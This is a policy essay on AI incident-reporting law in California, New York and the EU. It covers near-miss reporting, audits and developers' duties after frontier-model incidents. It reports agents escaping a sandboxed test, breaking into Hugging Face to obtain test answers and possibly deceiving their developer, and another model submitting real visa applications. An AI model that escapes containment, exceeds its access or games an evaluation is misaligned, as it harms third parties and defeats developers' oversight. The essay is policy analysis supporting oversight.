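On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that a State Department spokesman said a model in testing had submitted visa applications. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

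The visa applications prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

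Anthropic's disclosure was followed by a government demand, which might make other developers hesitate to volunteer bad news. But the warning also makes it riskier to stay silent and be found out. That risk is real for incidents that affect other people's systems. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts from test environments weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Threats give developers less reason to disclose a worrying result from an internal test, because outsiders are unlikely to discover it. State and EU penalties for failing to report have the same limitation.

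According to Reuters, when the task force met on 12 November, members discussed how to let providers of critical infrastructure, in sectors such as banking and energy, report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Legal protection for infrastructure providers alone would not reduce developers' fear of liability. There is some logic in treating the two groups differently, since a bank under attack is a victim while a developer may be partly responsible.

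The task force's next announcement came in early December, when six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month, with further steps due in January. The announcement did not settle the reporting standards, and none of the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) concerns incident reporting. The auditors could eventually help detect misreporting, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, but for now the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

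The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a partial safe harbour. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains that the Act lets companies share indicators of cyber threats and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. It would probably protect some of what a developer reports about an attack on its own systems or a flaw in a widely used program. It seems much less likely to cover a test showing that a model can deceive its users or help someone make a pathogen, because neither is information about a cyber threat.

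The Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods and sometimes let it lapse. Thirty-five business groups are calling for another ten years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill includes that extension, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it places new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work he regards as a threat to free speech.

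## How much of the proposal is now law, and what do the laws miss?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a government office. These laws cover much of what Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to learn after a model causes harm, but little of what they wanted reported beforehand. None requires developers to send reports to one another or to independent experts. The similarities don't show that the paper influenced the laws, since incident reporting already had many supporters when it appeared.

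### The laws compared

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked executive order. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident.

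| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Specified cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
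| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from the state's public-records law | Restricted access to summaries about internal use | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
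| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Same as California | Not as such |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments, and any incident that meets the definition | Same as California | Disputed for unreleased models |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company therefore cannot delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word. The 24-hour reports in both states go to an appropriate authority such as the police, as Davis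 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

The New York penalties come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), published before the state amended the law in March 2026. California can fine only companies above the revenue threshold, so a smaller frontier developer has to report but faces no penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. For a company just above the threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

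The reports required in California and New York can be very short, while Kolt and colleagues wanted much fuller ones. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York's has the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management.

The California law lets customers and journalists read some safety information, whereas the paper's proposal would give them none. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

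### The legal standing of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and it presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills in details that the Act leaves open, and it gives companies that sign and follow it a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it still had the same legal duty to report but had to show compliance another way.

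Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This handles timing better than the paper does, because the first report can be brief and the company can explain the incident later, once it has an explanation.

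The Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

### Internal use and training

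Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

This duty covers only the assessments a company makes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess these risks, but it sets no minimum for how thorough the assessments must be. Kolt and colleagues described an incentive to avoid testing, which the law leaves in place. Arnold and Llerena think minimum requirements would reduce it.

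California also restricts who can read the internal-use summaries. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not extend that permission to these summaries, and officials must limit access to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since these summaries may be the most relevant to national security. If a summary described a surprising advance in an unreleased model, federal specialists might never see it.

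SB 53 does not require developers to announce planned training runs, or to report the training data and computing details that Kolt and colleagues would send to governments. The EU comes closer by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. But officials may have less power after that notice, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in the first cases to test it.

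### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents built on two of the models, one of them unreleased, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

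California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
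- harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

An AI agent could apparently do $900 million of damage to another company without triggering any of the three, as long as nobody was hurt.

The fourth category is deception. Arnold and Llerena think that the agents may have deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to elicit this behaviour. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard to show for a break-in that injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. They object that a developer often cannot know whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and that one purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation.

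OpenAI notified European authorities of the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, after the breach. By October the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked other companies (first reported by Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

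Reporting an incident does not guarantee that anyone will explain why it happened. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. OpenAI's investigation was voluntary and, according to GovAI, left important questions unanswered.

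Both companies disclosed this incident, so the gap in California's law did not keep it secret, but outsiders lacked detail. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a four-item form would not answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar events had happened before. The last question proved important. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the attack. An early report might have led someone to ask about the test environment in time, provided OpenAI had noticed the breakout.

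In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" might extend the requirement to some failed attacks. An executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) doubted that smaller competitors could absorb the costs as easily as OpenAI. That is a fair concern about monitoring, which OpenAI says needs a lot of engineering and computing power, but a brief incident report costs little.

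### Should developers have to report near misses?

In the Hugging Face breach, the agents broke into another company's systems, so it was not a near miss. A near miss would be a similar escape that OpenAI's staff stopped before the agents reached anyone else. California could cover cases like the Hugging Face breach just by lowering its threshold for harm.

GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its argument starts from how the public learned of the recent cases: from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and developers' own announcements. If existing duties did not bring even successful attacks to light, an escape that harmed nobody is still less likely to become known. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, where two of the paper's authors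 worked, so its agreement with the paper is not surprising.)

The Frontier Model Forum took the opposite view in May 2026, before the breach. It regards near misses as relevant to safety but better suited to voluntary sharing. It argues that overly broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare their reports. It also argues that overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

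GovAI's position assumes that developers will recognise near misses and that someone will have time to study the reports. The Forum's position assumes that companies will share embarrassing events voluntarily and that the warnings will reach everyone who needs them. The latter assumption looks weaker, because the Forum's agreement connects only its members, so regulators and other developers would learn about a near miss only if a company chose to tell them separately. The Forum's argument about the volume of reports is stronger, because capable agents may try to get around restrictions thousands of times during testing, mostly without consequence.

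How much the number of reports matters depends on what they are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the proposal, lists several uses, including preventing repeat incidents, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. Insurers need consistent counts, and a brief entry per event may be enough for that. Preventing a repeat requires a detailed account of what went wrong, so a few good accounts would be more useful than many brief entries.

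A workable rule could therefore treat near misses differently according to how close they came to causing harm. Developers would promptly report any case in which a model escaped its test environment or gained unauthorised access to a system, even if no harm followed. They would count lesser attempts by type in a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events because they cost less and let staff deal with the problem first. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues generally prefer to begin frontier AI regulation with broad principles, but they argue that reporting rules should be specific. That seems right here, because officials can check whether a company reported an escape on time much more easily than whether it was open enough about its risks.

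### Checking that reports are true

The paper proposes two remedies for misreporting, penalties and auditors, and California has enacted only the first. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general enforces this rule, but would first need some reason to suspect that a statement is false.

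That reason may come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The public can report incidents too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report if the breach had met the definition. Public reporting is a useful addition to a framework in which only developers report, since victims sometimes notice an attack first.

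Audit requirements are less advanced. Illinois requires annual independent audits (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). California passed two laws about auditors in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors that starts in 2029.

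An auditor also needs records. LaRoche mainly objects that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a company must keep. If a developer deletes the logs of an agent's actions, an investigator may be unable to tell a deliberate omission from an honest mistake. GovAI would specify which data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Requiring developers to keep logs seems the best place to start, since it costs little compared with an audit and every later check depends on those logs.

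### Using the reports

Reports are of little use to an agency that lacks the staff or powers to act on them. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response and now takes confidential reports through an online portal. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports, but the law's reporting provisions include no dedicated funding and no power to demand further information.

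The Forum and its critics largely agree that governments need the capacity to respond to the reports they receive. The Forum warns that a reporting mandate does not create this capacity, and wants governments to build it alongside the mandate. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers and the authority to refine the reporting rules as they learn. They also want states to pass information to federal specialists, and governments to warn companies with the same vulnerability. They argue that without such steps, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

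Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that how incident information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They see the law chiefly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and say the state still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, a threshold that excluded the Hugging Face breach is a serious flaw. The first official evidence on how the system works is due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

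SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules, if the office designates one with equivalent or stricter standards. Once a developer chooses this option, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law, which makes even voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Companies would avoid reporting twice, but California might then receive no reports itself.

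California's government now wants to go much further. The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's authors, was among the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, though this doesn't show that the paper shaped them.

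The shutdown power would give officials a way to act on an alarming report, which responsible reporting does not. Most of these changes would need new legislation. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless legislators pass them as urgent measures, which requires a two-thirds vote.
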